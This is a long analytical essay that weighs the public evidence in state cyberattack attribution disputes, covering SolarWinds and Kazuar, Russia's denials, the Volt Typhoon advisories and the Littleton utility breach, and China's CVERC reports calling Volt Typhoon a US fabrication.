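Both programs used the same formula to choose a random delay before contacting their controllers, and both waited unusually long. Kazuar's default was two to four weeks. Both also used FNV-1a, a common algorithm that turns text into a number, and altered it by adding the same kind of extra step at the end, though each used a different constant. They also generated victim IDs in similar ways.

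Kaspersky considered three such coincidences "kind of suspicious", but stressed that none of the code was identical. It listed five possible explanations:

- The same group wrote both programs.
- Sunburst's developers borrowed ideas or code from Kazuar.
- Both groups got their malware from the same source.
- A Kazuar developer moved to the other team.
- Sunburst's developers planted the similarities to shift the blame.

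To the question of who was behind the attack, Kaspersky answered, "Honestly, we don't know."

The dates count somewhat against a frame-up. The earliest Sunburst sample with the altered algorithm was from February 2020, while the closest match in Kazuar did not appear until about November. To copy the algorithm from Kazuar, Sunburst's developers would have needed a version that nobody else had noticed. But this argument covers only the algorithm. The delay formula and the method for generating ID codes had been in Kazuar for years, so a forger with an old sample could have imitated them.

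Kaspersky is a Russian company, so the Kremlin could hardly dismiss its report as Russophobia. Kaspersky also published the samples' identifying codes so that other researchers could check its work. The comparison pointed towards a group linked to the FSB, but the US government later blamed the SVR. Kaspersky's findings therefore give modest support to the January wording, "likely Russian in origin", but do little to show which Russian agency was responsible.

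### Russia's replies

The Russian embassy in Washington responded within a day of FireEye's report. "Russia does not conduct offensive operations in the cyber domain," it wrote, according to TASS's *Cyberattacks contradict Russia's foreign policy principles*. The embassy also complained that Washington had not answered President Putin's September offer to restore cooperation on information security.

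The embassy's denial contained nothing specific about SolarWinds and was so broad that the GRU's operation in The Hague is enough to refute it. A week later, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the accusations "absolutely unfounded" and "a continuation of blind Russophobia", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies Role in U.S. Cyber Attacks* (2020).

In January a Russian agency created by the FSB warned the country's businesses to prepare for American retaliation. The alert presented Russia as the likely victim and cited threats of attacks on critical infrastructure, but the White House had done little more than repeat that it reserved the right to respond, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Government Agency Warns Firms of US Attack*.

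The warning is not evidence of guilt, because an innocent government that expected to be punished by mistake would also prepare. Russia also had some reason to worry. In March the New York Times reported that the United States was planning covert cyberstrikes on Russian networks, which the Kremlin called alarming, according to RFE/RL's *Kremlin* (2021). When the sanctions came in April, an American official said that parts of the response would "remain unseen".

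The SVR itself responded on the day Washington named it, dismissing the charge as nonsense and praising its own "supreme professionalism", according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Intelligence Calls U.S. Cyber Attack Claims Nonsense* (2021).

Its director, Sergei Naryshkin, said in a BBC interview in May that he was "flattered" by the accusation but could not claim other people's "creative achievements" as his own, according to BBC News' *SolarWinds hack*. He compared the charge to "a bad detective novel". Then he quoted documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, to suggest that American and British agencies used similar methods. He said he did not want to assert that a US agency had carried out the attack, "but the tactics are similar".

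Naryshkin could disown this counter-accusation if anyone asked him to prove it. Similar tactics are weak evidence, and if they count at all, they also implicate the SVR. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the BBC that the hackers' tactics, techniques and tools matched "many years of SVR activity".

Martin also asked why the United States would hack itself, and why so many people would go along with "such a pointless act of deception". He had worked for one of the accusing governments, but readers can weigh his question without trusting him. A staged attack would have meant breaking into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, then keeping everyone involved quiet, and Naryshkin's hint did not explain any of this.

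### Why a spying charge is different

On the April press call, a reporter asked why SolarWinds deserved such a response when the United States and its allies also spy online. An official replied that the operation was unusually broad, that hackers can move from spying to disruption faster than defenders can react, and that private companies bore much of the cost of cleaning up.

The point about disruption is the least convincing of these reasons, because almost any spy with access to a network could disrupt it, including an American one. Neuberger had said in February that investigators had not ruled out that data had been deleted or altered, but in April the officials spoke only of what the SVR could "potentially disrupt". The breadth of the operation is debatable, because about 18,000 customers received the tampered update but the hackers went further into only a small fraction of their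 networks. The burden on bystanders is the strongest reason, because thousands of organisations that the SVR may never have cared about had to check their systems.

The official called activities like SolarWinds "reckless and unacceptable" but did not say they were illegal. International law does not clearly forbid peacetime spying, so Washington would have struggled to show a breach, and it did not need one to expel diplomats or bar US banks from buying Russian bonds. Another American official had said more bluntly that there was "a price to be paid for getting caught" even if the hack technically counted as foreign espionage, according to The CyberWire.

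Naryshkin's remark about Western methods works better as a charge of hypocrisy than as evidence of who carried out the hack. If American agencies also tamper with software to spy on foreign governments, Washington's claim that the SVR broke a rule is weaker, though the SVR could still have carried out the hack. Many security experts seem to have agreed that the hack broke no rule. The BBC's cyber reporter, Joe Tidy, described a consensus in the field that it was "fair game".

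Russia could have admitted the operation and defended it on those grounds, but an admission would have confirmed the SVR's methods and made the sanctions easier to justify. States rarely admit to spying in any case, so a denial is even less informative than it would be after a destructive attack. A spy chief can also deny an operation while enjoying the credit for it, as Naryshkin did when he said he was "flattered" by the accusation. An official would be unlikely to say that if his service were accused of shutting down a hospital's surgery systems.

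The two sides kept talking despite the accusation. In the week of the sanctions, Biden proposed a summit with Putin. Naryshkin told the BBC that he was back in contact with the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and hoped to meet him soon.

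## Volt Typhoon: what Western governments alleged and what evidence they published

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers who have broken into American power, water, transport and telecommunications companies. The US government says the group works for the Chinese state and is pre-positioning, meaning that it keeps access to these networks so that it can disrupt them later. Unlike the charges over NotPetya and SolarWinds, this one is mainly about possible future disruption, since no published account describes the group shutting anything down. China denies the charge, and its virus response center, CVERC, has called Volt Typhoon an American fabrication.

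### The first warnings

Microsoft (2023) made the group public on 24 May 2023, describing it as state-sponsored, based in China and active since mid-2021, with victims in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Guam is an American island in the western Pacific with military bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan. Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. But it also wrote that the behaviour it had observed suggested spying and an effort to stay hidden as long as possible, and that it could not see other parts of the group's activity.

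The Five Eyes agencies published a technical advisory the same day. The summary of NSA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land* (2023) linked the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said private companies had found it in American infrastructure, but did not mention sabotage. The advisory gave examples of the group's commands and ways to detect them.

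### Why the intruders left so few clues

The group usually got in through a firewall or similar device at the edge of a network. It took login details from the device and used them to sign in to other machines as an employee would. It then ran commands using Windows' built-in tools, which administrators use every day. This method, known as "living off the land", can avoid alerts from security software that looks for new programs on a computer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) explained that it also limits what standard logs record.

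Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, said the intruders were "leaving no trace behind", as quoted in Intelligence Community News' *China state-sponsored cyber actor using built-in network tools to target CI sector*. That was an exaggeration, because the advisory listed commands they had typed, but those commands are little help in identifying the intruders' nationality. One command the group often used copies the file that holds a network's usernames and scrambled passwords, and it looks the same whoever types it. Kaspersky was able to compare Sunburst's code with that of Kazuar, which was used in earlier attacks, but investigators can't make such a comparison when the intruders use no custom malware.

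The hours when the hackers were active are also less useful for attribution. American agencies later reported that in some break-ins the hackers may have avoided using stolen logins outside normal working hours, so as not to trigger alerts. The login times would then reflect the victim's office hours rather than the hackers' own.

The group also sent its traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices. The victim's logs record only the last router. That router may be in the victim's own city, so the traffic can get past systems that block foreign connections. To trace the traffic further back, investigators need records from the router or its internet provider, and home routers keep few. They have to repeat this for every router in the chain, and the routers may be in several countries.

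### Lumen's evidence from the routers

Lumen Technologies, an American internet carrier, could see some of these chains because it handles a large share of internet traffic. Lumen (2023) announced on 13 December that its research team, Black Lotus Labs, had found a network of hijacked routers and firewalls, which it called the KV-botnet. One part, JDY, scanned the internet for targets. The hackers ran the other part, KV, by hand and apparently saved it for valuable targets. It usually had fewer than 100 newly infected devices a month.

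According to Lumen's *Routers Roasting on an Open Firewall*, some of the firewalls were relaying traffic for networks that Volt Typhoon had broken into. Activity also fell after Microsoft and the Five Eyes published reports exposing the group. Lumen's summary dates the lull to June and early July 2023, while the body of its report gives late May until August. With either set of dates, the operators seem to have reacted to the Microsoft and Five Eyes reports, which suggests that those reports were about them. The lull does not show where the operators were, since hackers anywhere might have reacted the same way.

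Lumen reported that the operators ran the network from internet addresses in China, during hours that matched the Chinese working day. This is the most specific public evidence of a Chinese origin. Such hours are easy to fake and fit Taiwan and Singapore as well as Beijing, and an address in China could belong to a hijacked computer. But a forger would have had to maintain the deception for the 16 months that Lumen charted, on a network designed to stay hidden. Someone trying to frame China would presumably want the activity to be noticed sooner.

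Outsiders cannot check Lumen's traffic records. Lumen concluded that only Chinese state-sponsored organisations used the botnet, but it based this partly on others' published reports and thanked Microsoft for its help. Its report is therefore not fully independent confirmation of Microsoft's.

In December 2023 the FBI got court permission to enter hundreds of infected routers in the United States and delete the malware. Most were old Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. The FBI also cut the routers' connections to the botnet, but restarting a router would undo that protection. Announcing the operation on 31 January 2024, FBI director Christopher Wray said China's hackers were "pre-positioning to cause real-world harm to American citizens".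 The court's permission adds little to the case against China, because judges grant such orders at the government's request without hearing from the accused.

### The advisory of February 2024

About a week later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI put the charge of pre-positioning into a formal assessment, saying they had "high confidence" in it (CISA, 2024). They said the hackers were using office networks to get within reach of operational technology, the equipment that controls machinery such as pumps and electrical switches. They based the assessment on their own investigations at the victims' sites, so they had evidence Microsoft may have lacked nine months earlier.

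The agencies also reported "indications" that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years, which would date the access to early 2019 or earlier, more than two years before Microsoft's starting date. The group deletes logs, and the agencies did not explain how they dated its intrusions.

The other Five Eyes countries co-signed the advisory, but only the American agencies made the "high confidence" assessment. Canada's cyber agency thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than that to American infrastructure. The Australian and New Zealand agencies said only that their countries' infrastructure could be vulnerable to similar activity.

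The most detailed case in the advisory is that of an unnamed water utility. CISA and its partners said the hackers signed in with an administrator's stolen login and moved through the network over nine months. They reached a server next to the control equipment and looked through its list of saved connections. This "potentially" gave them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. At one victim, they copied diagrams of control equipment and "likely" sent them out of the network. At another, they had reached one control system and could have moved to a second.

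### The utility at Littleton

The electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people near Boston, is one of the few victims to have spoken publicly. On a Friday afternoon in November 2023, a man who said he was from the FBI called its general manager, Nick Lawler. He told Lawler that Volt Typhoon had hacked the utility, along with about 200 other organisations, and asked him to click on a link in his personal email. Lawler thought it sounded like a scam and rang the FBI's local office, according to the American Public Power Association. He was not convinced until federal agents came to his office on Monday and he saw the activity logs.

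The hackers got in through a firewall that an outside contractor had failed to patch. Anyone with an administrator's login could then reach the whole network. The utility had recently begun installing sensors from the industrial security firm Dragos, which found the hackers moving between machines close to the control equipment. The hackers had been inside for about 300 days and had stolen information about that equipment, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. Dragos found no sign that they had taken sensitive customer data.

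Federal officials asked to keep watching the hackers, so the utility left its network exposed for about another month. It then rebuilt the network from scratch. Investigators caught the hackers before they could operate any equipment, according to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*.

Dragos published its account to promote its sensors, but Lawler's confirmation makes the break-in hard to doubt, since a utility has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure of its own security. His account is much weaker evidence of who did it, because he learned that from the FBI.

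He was also puzzled that anyone would target the utility, which has no power stations and is not part of the high-voltage grid. Tim Haugh, who ran the NSA until April 2025, told CBS News that Littleton offered China no economic advantage and no intelligence. "The only value would be for use in a crisis or a conflict," he said. Haugh thought trouble in American towns would distract the US government and make it harder to send forces to the Pacific.

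### What outsiders can check

The public evidence is strongest on how the hackers worked and weakest on who directed them.

| Claim | What the accusers published | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers broke into American utilities and other infrastructure | Accounts of several break-ins, with commands and log entries to look for | Victims, in their own logs |
| They relayed traffic through hijacked routers | Analysis of the malware and addresses of control servers | Other security companies |
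| Operators ran the routers from China | A description of Lumen's traffic records | Lumen and anyone it shows the records to |
| The Chinese state directed the hackers | The agencies' statement that it did | Nobody outside the governments concerned |
| The aim is to disrupt services in a crisis | Reasoning from the choice of targets and the files taken | Anyone can judge the reasoning, but most victims are unnamed |

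None of these documents names a Chinese agency, unit or officer, whereas the accusers in the NotPetya and SolarWinds cases eventually named at least an agency. Their term, "state-sponsored", could cover most of Healey's scale of state responsibility. The Western agencies may well have intercepts that settle the matter, but they have not said so. Remarks that Chinese officials reportedly made at a private meeting in Geneva bear on Chinese responsibility more directly than anything in the advisories.

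### Preparing for sabotage or spying

The argument for sabotage starts from the fact that the hackers mostly stole passwords, came back for fresh ones, and did little else once inside. This is odd for spies who want a steady supply of documents. At one victim, they probably copied the password file from three servers over four years. In some cases they also tested whether manufacturers' default passwords would let them into control equipment. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, called the targets "very strategic" and added, "It's not a spray and pray," as quoted by Fortune (2024).

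A sceptic can point out that the same access is useful for both spying and sabotage, as American officials argued about SolarWinds. The agencies endorsed industry reports that Volt Typhoon does not send data out of its victims' networks, but they also described a case in which it probably took files on control equipment. Stealing diagrams of a rival's power grid is a kind of spying, and military planners collect such information for wars that may never happen.

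The choice of Littleton may also mean less than Haugh thinks. The hackers could have searched for unpatched firewalls and kept whatever access they got. Lumen considered most of the router infections opportunistic, though it was describing the relays, not the final targets. Small victims can also be useful to spies because some, as the agencies noted, provide services to larger organisations. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, September 2026), a review for a European research database, still called Volt Typhoon a "long-running espionage campaign", though one "assessed to be prepositioning".

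Opportunism could explain how the hackers got into Littleton, but it is a weaker explanation for why they stayed for 300 days and stole information about its control equipment. The public evidence therefore makes it likely that Volt Typhoon wanted to be able to disrupt these systems. It is much weaker evidence of when China would use that ability, because that depends on a decision its leaders may not have made.

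### Findings from 2026

American officials have not softened the accusation, and more countries have joined the technical warnings. In April 2026 CISA and agencies from Britain, Germany, Japan and other countries warned about Chinese groups, including Volt Typhoon, that hide behind networks of hijacked devices. They described these networks as a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable" way to connect across the internet, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). By June the JDY scanning network was back with about 1,500 devices, according to ITPro's *Security experts sound alarm over 'expanded' China-linked botnet*.

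*China-Linked Hacking Group Targets Critical Infrastructure* (gHale, 2026) reports that in August the FBI, the NSA and a US military cyber unit issued guidance on QTFY, a China-linked group that had built its own botnet and traded hacking tools with freelancers. Risky Business' *China's private sector botnets are worth disrupting* says QTFY's customers include the Chinese military and China's Ministry of State Security. This is more specific than anything in the Volt Typhoon advisories, but it concerns a different network. Investigators also face a new difficulty if several agencies use the same supplier's routers, because tracing an attack to those routers identifies the supplier but not the customer. Lumen's *The infrastructure quartermaster* describes a provider that gives Chinese espionage groups this kind of shared cover.

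Lumen published the newest findings on Volt Typhoon on 28 October. Since late 2023 the group has sent traffic through short-lived chains of hijacked devices, which Lumen calls Silent Train, and it relied on them more after the FBI cleaned up the KV-botnet. The hackers could build a new chain in under two minutes and used it for about four hours on average, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, including water, energy and transport organisations. Unnamed sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said Energy Department facilities were also affected.

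Michael Horka, Lumen's lead researcher, told Kapko that the group works hard to make its operations difficult to discover and trace. That effort suggests a well-funded organisation, but it does not show whether the group was spying or preparing for sabotage, since a state would have reason to hide either. Outside checks are also harder because the chains of routers are short-lived. By the time a victim finds the break-in, the routers may hold no trace of it, and a large carrier such as Lumen may have the best remaining records.

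## China's three reports calling Volt Typhoon a US fabrication

China responded to the Volt Typhoon charge at much greater length than Russia did to the charges over NotPetya and SolarWinds. China's virus response center, CVERC, published reports in April, July and October 2024 with a national antivirus laboratory and 360 Digital Security Group, a Chinese security company. The reports contain file fingerprints, internet addresses and leaked American documents, so outsiders can check parts of the argument. CVERC also changed its account of what had happened over the course of the three reports.

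| Report | Who broke into the networks | What Washington allegedly wanted | Main new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Dark Power, a ransomware gang | Bigger cybersecurity budgets | Five shared internet addresses |
| July 2024 | Dark Power, though US agencies "fabricated" an attack on a base in Guam | Renewal of a surveillance law, Section 702 | Changes to an American firm's report |
| October 2024 | US agencies posing as someone else | Cover for their own hacking, and Section 702 | Leaked US documents and code |

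### Five shared internet addresses

Microsoft and the Five Eyes agencies had ended their 2023 warnings with lists of file fingerprints, codes that each identify one piece of software. CVERC's April report, *Volt Typhoon* (2024), describes how its analysts merged these lists into 29 samples and found 13 of them on VirusTotal, Google's public malware database. The database linked the 13 samples to five recurring internet addresses, so the analysts searched for other attacks with ties to the same addresses. They found many, including attacks by a ransomware gang called Dark Power, which had ties to all five addresses.

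Dark Power steals a victim's files, encrypts the originals and threatens to publish the copies unless the victim pays. It attacked at least ten organisations in March 2023 alone. CVERC pointed out that the gang used Windows' own tools, as Volt Typhoon did. It also pointed out that a cyberattack had interrupted service at Guam's largest telecommunications company that month. It concluded that Volt Typhoon was more likely a criminal group than a state.

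A shared address can be good evidence if the attackers controlled it, but CVERC did not show that either group controlled any of the five. It also did not explain what connected the files to the addresses, or say whether Dark Power was the only group with ties to all five.

The addresses suggest an innocent explanation. Two are in a Microsoft range, and two are in a range belonging to Akamai, which delivers web pages and downloads for other companies. The fifth belonged to a similar delivery network. Windows computers routinely contact such servers to fetch updates or check security certificates. VirusTotal runs suspicious files on test computers and records the connections those computers make, so a file's record can include background traffic from Windows. That is probably why two of the addresses appeared with all 13 samples.

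Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of other groups' malware samples on VirusTotal have these addresses in their records. Even if Dark Power's samples always had them, finding them in Volt Typhoon's files would only double the odds that Dark Power was responsible. A reader who had put that probability at 1% would raise it to about 2%.

The use of Windows' own tools is no stronger evidence of a link. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored cyber actor living off the land to evade detection* warned that administrators routinely use many of the commands it lists.

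The two groups also behaved differently. Dark Power left a ransom note, whereas the hackers at the Littleton utility stayed hidden for about 300 days, until the FBI told the utility's manager about them. Microsoft traced Volt Typhoon's activity back to mid-2021, about 18 months before anyone reported seeing Dark Power. Dark Power had been inactive for months by July 2024, but Lumen was still reporting on Volt Typhoon's new router chains in October 2026.

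CVERC also searched VirusTotal for the malware and addresses that Lumen had listed for the KV-botnet, and found nothing connecting them to Microsoft's or the Five Eyes' lists. This is a fair reason to want more evidence from Lumen. But Lumen had linked the botnet to Volt Typhoon by watching hijacked firewalls relay traffic for networks that Volt Typhoon had broken into, and VirusTotal might have no trace of that traffic.

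### ThreatMon's missing page

CVERC's information about Dark Power came from an April 2023 report by the American security firm ThreatMon. The report's table of contents listed internet addresses on page 16, but that page had none. CVERC's analysts moved the picture on the back cover and found the list underneath, with all five of their addresses on it.

ThreatMon then replaced the report. The new version had 20 pages instead of 17 and no longer contained the hidden list, according to Global Times' *US company revises evidence after truth about 'Volt Typhoon' revealed by China* (2024). CVERC's researchers told the newspaper, which the Chinese Communist Party controls, that the US government had ordered the change. They cited an anonymous source inside ThreatMon. CVERC had never presented a human source before, according to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless'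 claims*.

ThreatMon's chief technology officer, Gökhan Yüceler, told The Record that the company had removed the addresses because later analysis suggested they might be wrong. He denied any American pressure and said the company's research did not support a link between Dark Power and Volt Typhoon. He added that unrelated attacks can share indicators, so drawing firm conclusions from shared indicators is misleading.

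CVERC responded in October in *Volt Typhoon III*, which pointed out that ThreatMon had deleted the whole page, including the addresses of the gang's control servers and cryptocurrency wallets, and asked whether all of these could have been wrong. It also complained that ThreatMon had not explained the change in the new version or corrected the table of contents.

These are reasonable questions, and ThreatMon could have answered them by publishing a corrected list. But a company has its own reasons to withdraw a doubtful page when a foreign government is using its work in this way. In Check Your Fact's *Beijing Claims 'Volt Typhoon' Is A US Disinformation Campaign* (2024), Quentin Hodgson, a researcher at the think tank RAND, suggested another possibility, that the hidden list might have been left over from an old file template.

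CVERC's anonymous source is hard to assess. ThreatMon told Check Your Fact that "no authorized ThreatMon personnel" had given information to CVERC, which doesn't rule out that an unauthorized employee did. Even if someone in Washington had pressured the firm, that would not make Dark Power responsible for the break-ins. Removing the list would also have done little to hide it, since CVERC had already published pictures of it.

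CVERC had also cited a blog post by Trellix, another American security firm, about Dark Power. John Fokker, Trellix's head of threat intelligence, said that CVERC had used the post "to support a false conclusion", according to The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*.

CVERC treated a cautious statement by a third firm, Mandiant, as contradicting US agencies. The agencies had warned that Volt Typhoon was exploiting flaws in network devices, including the product Ivanti Connect Secure. Mandiant had seen a group probe that product and had "medium confidence" that the group was Volt Typhoon, but wrote that it had not directly observed Volt Typhoon break in through it. Mandiant was describing only what it had seen itself, as The Record pointed out, and the agencies could have seen more.

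### Budgets, contracts and Section 702

CVERC at first claimed that Washington had invented a Chinese threat to get more money for cybersecurity. On 31 January 2024, the Justice Department announced that it had cleaned up the KV-botnet, and the heads of the main US cybersecurity agencies testified to a House committee about Chinese hackers. The president's budget request was due five days later but came out in March. It proposed a record $13 billion for cybersecurity at civilian agencies, 10% more than the year before. CISA's share would rise by $103 million to $3 billion.

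CVERC also noted that Lumen had won a $110 million Pentagon contract about five weeks before publishing its findings on the botnet, and that Microsoft had received its first orders under a $9 billion Pentagon cloud-computing programme two months before naming Volt Typhoon. CVERC gave only the programme's total value, but an account in Global Times put Microsoft's first orders at about $3.8 million, which is trivial for a company of its size. CISA's budget increase was also small, at less than 4%.

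The timing does not help show whether the hackers were Chinese spies, criminals or imaginary. The agencies may well have chosen the date with Congress in mind, because officials who want money tend to talk about threats, but they would do so in all three cases.

In July CVERC focused more on Section 702, a law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants and that was due to expire at the end of 2023. According to *U.S. fabrication of 'Volt Typhoon' to smear China* (2024), an article by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, CVERC divided the alleged plot into three phases. CVERC claimed that from January to May 2023, US officials lobbied for the law, fabricated an attack on an American base in Guam and told Microsoft to write it up. Until January 2024, they allegedly used the story to frighten members of Congress into a temporary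 extension, and then used it to get the law renewed in April.

One of CVERC's examples is a speech FBI director Christopher Wray gave on 18 April 2024, a day before the temporary extension ran out. He warned that Chinese hackers were waiting for the right moment to strike American infrastructure. CVERC's researchers asked Global Times how that could be true when the US government had announced months earlier that it had thwarted the hackers. Wray's warning could still be true because the FBI had cleaned the hijacked routers, not the networks of the power and water companies that the hackers had already entered.

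The researchers also cited a statement by Netgear that it had found no attacks exploiting flaws in its products. Netgear makes some of the routers the hackers were said to have hijacked. But a manufacturer may not hear about attacks on old models it no longer supports, and many of the routers in the botnet were old, unsupported models.

Hodgson told Check Your Fact that CVERC had listed events in sequence without showing that one caused another. The debate over Section 702 also lasted more than a year, so almost any warning about Chinese hackers would have come shortly before or after some step in it. Congress renewed the law for only two years, which would be a small gain for a plot as elaborate as the one CVERC alleged.

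Officials also had an honest reason to mention the hackers when they asked for the law. *China's Influence Ops*, an analysis by the American security company SentinelOne, judges that Section 702 very likely lets US agencies watch what Chinese hackers do on hijacked devices inside the United States. If so, the law and the warnings were connected because the agencies were using the law to track real hackers.

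The alleged plot would also have required many people to keep quiet. CGTN listed the White House, four government departments, members of Congress and the other Five Eyes countries' agencies among the participants. The Record noted that Bitdefender and Secureworks, two security companies that CVERC did not name as plotters in that account, had also reported Volt Typhoon break-ins. The plotters would also have had to get the staff of a small Massachusetts utility to cooperate, or plant the activity in its logs.

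### Marble and the leaked documents

The October report, with "Lie to me" on its cover, is mostly about leaked American secrets. The leak most relevant to attribution concerns Marble, a toolkit for disguising malware. WikiLeaks published its source code in 2017 and said it came from the CIA.

According to CVERC, programmers run malware through Marble, which replaces readable words in the code with gibberish, using any of more than 100 methods. This removes clues that investigators could use to link one program to another. Marble can also insert foreign text. CVERC found Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Korean and Persian strings in a test example that came with the source code, and concluded that the tool's makers intended to frame countries where those languages are spoken.

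That is one plausible reading, since four of the languages are spoken in countries or regions that American spies watch closely, and the fifth is spoken in both Koreas. But programmers also put foreign words into tests to check that their software handles other alphabets. The test example does not show that anyone used Marble to frame China in a real operation.

Marble is an even weaker explanation for Volt Typhoon. The hackers mostly signed in with stolen passwords and typed ordinary Windows commands, which left little code to disguise. The malware on the hijacked routers is a partial exception, but Marble could not have faked the Chinese addresses and working hours that Lumen reported.

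Marble gives sceptics some reason to think Washington might fabricate evidence, as the GRU allegedly did when it imitated North Korean malware.

CVERC also published pages from documents of the United States and its Five Eyes partners that describe influence operations using the verbs "deny", "disrupt", "degrade" and "deceive". It wrote that these covered "all the core elements of Volt Typhoon", and inferred that Volt Typhoon was a false-flag operation, meaning one disguised as someone else's work. The verbs could describe almost any cyberattack, so the match is weak evidence. CVERC more or less conceded that its case was not technical when it wrote that technical analysis alone was "far from enough" to see through the alleged hoax.

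Some of the October report's evidence cannot be checked. CVERC reported that more than 50 cybersecurity experts from the United States, Europe, Asia and elsewhere had contacted it to say that the evidence linking Volt Typhoon to China was inadequate. It did not name them, identify their employers or publish their messages. The only expert it quoted was an unnamed Australian commentator, whose article it linked to. The quoted passage called Volt Typhoon mostly fiction, invented to extend American surveillance powers. CVERC's July report had made the same argument, so the commentator may have been repeating it.

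Fifty specialists could well have reasonable doubts that the public evidence proves the accusers' case, but such doubts are very different from believing that American agencies staged the attacks.

### A gang, an invention or a false flag

CVERC's April account was at least coherent. A criminal gang could have broken into American networks, and the US government could have blamed China for its own reasons. By July CVERC said the US government had also "fabricated" an attack in Guam. By October it called Volt Typhoon a false-flag operation, which would mean that American agencies had done the hacking themselves or made it up.

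CVERC did try to reconcile the accounts. In October it wrote that American agencies could imitate criminal gangs' methods to create fake groups, and said it had explained this in July. But if Volt Typhoon was an American imitation of a gang, Dark Power was not responsible. The shared addresses would also be part of the disguise, and so lose what little value they had as evidence.

China's foreign ministry claimed both that Volt Typhoon was a criminal gang and that the US had fabricated the case against China, sometimes in the same answer. On the day of the first report, spokesman Lin Jian said that Volt Typhoon was "actually" the Dark Power gang, which had no state sponsor, and that American agencies and companies had been secretly piecing together false evidence (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on April 15, 2024*, 2024). In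 July he said that the NSA and FBI had conceived the campaign, and he accused Washington of pressing a security company to rewrite an analysis that "proves" Volt Typhoon to be a ransomware group (Xinhua, *China urges U.S. to stop smearing China, contribute to cyberspace security*, 2024). Later that week ThreatMon said that its research did not prove this.

After the October report, another spokeswoman, Mao Ning, repeated that Volt Typhoon was "in fact" an international ransomware group. She also said that the United States inserted Chinese text into code to frame other countries (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up*, 2024). In December, the ministry again called the group a ransomware organisation and accused American agencies and companies of a conspiracy (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024).

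The ministry stated as fact that a gang was responsible, and went on doing so after CVERC had moved to a different explanation. It could have argued, as a defence lawyer might, that either a gang or the Americans could be responsible and that nobody had proved which. Either story would clear China, which may be why the ministry had little need to choose.

### Where China has a point

CVERC has a much stronger case when it complains about what the accusers left out. It wrote in April that Microsoft and the Five Eyes had described how the hackers worked but labelled them Chinese "without any attribution details". That was a fair description of the 2023 warnings, and the later advisories added little evidence of who the hackers were.

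American officials also did little to answer CVERC's technical argument. CISA's executive director, Brandon Wales, called the Chinese claims "outlandish" and told Check Your Fact that the agency stood by its February 2024 findings. He did not explain what was wrong with the five addresses. An explanation would not have required revealing secrets, and it would have helped readers who had no particular reason to trust CISA.

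Much of what CVERC wrote about American surveillance is well documented. It cited leaked NSA documents about tapping undersea cables and collecting data from American internet companies, and a map showing more than 50,000 spying implants around the world. It also reproduced a photograph of NSA technicians opening Cisco equipment on its way to a customer so they could plant a backdoor. The NSA used the term "pre-position" for this, and American officials now use the same term for Volt Typhoon.

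CVERC also described American eavesdropping on the leaders of France and Germany and on officials in Japan. It cited a US surveillance court document, released in May 2023, on the FBI's misuse of Section 702 data. The misuse included searches for people connected with the Capitol riot and the Black Lives Matter protests.

Like the leaks that Naryshkin quoted over SolarWinds, this evidence supports a charge of hypocrisy but shows very little about who broke into the networks. It also gives a neutral government grounds to distrust American statements about hacking. CVERC described the US base in Guam as a source of attacks on China rather than a victim, but an American hacking centre would be an obvious target for Chinese hackers.

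CVERC's complaint about names is also fair. Microsoft names state-backed groups after weather events, with "Typhoon" for China, and CVERC noted that none of the eight countries on Microsoft's 2023 list belonged to the Five Eyes. Western companies publish far more about Chinese and Russian hackers than about American ones, so even if their findings are accurate, a reader who relied on them would get a lopsided view of which countries hack others.

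Richard Forno, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, thought CVERC's July report read like the work of "entry-level conspiracy theorists". But he told Check Your Fact that governments use major cyber incidents to justify new laws, and that this could be the "nugget of truth" that made the rest believable.

### Readers in five languages

SentinelOne found no new evidence in the October report and thought it was more useful for understanding what China wanted. It identified three audiences for the report, starting with Americans who already disliked the surveillance law Section 702. CVERC mentioned the law 13 times and stressed how it affected ordinary Americans. If Congress let the law lapse, US agencies would have more trouble tracking Chinese hackers. SentinelOne pointed out that the cybersecurity editor of The Register, a Western technology news site,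 had already argued that Volt Typhoon was an excuse to keep the law.

The second audience was inside China. A Communist Party directive known as Document 79 calls for removing foreign technology from government systems, and CVERC spent several pages on Microsoft's ties to American intelligence. It also brought up Recall, a Windows feature that records what users do on their computers. SentinelOne thought this material would help the case for replacing Microsoft's products, though it noted that CVERC had no authority to make that decision.

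European governments were the third audience. Germany had arrested people accused of spying for China earlier in 2024, and the Dutch had publicly blamed China for hacking. SentinelOne thought CVERC wanted to shift attention to American spying. SentinelOne is an American security company with its own interest in the dispute, and it was inferring motives from the text. Its reading of the European audience is still persuasive, because CVERC issued the October report in French, German and Japanese as well as Chinese and English, and devoted about a quarter of it to American spying on France, Germany and Japan.

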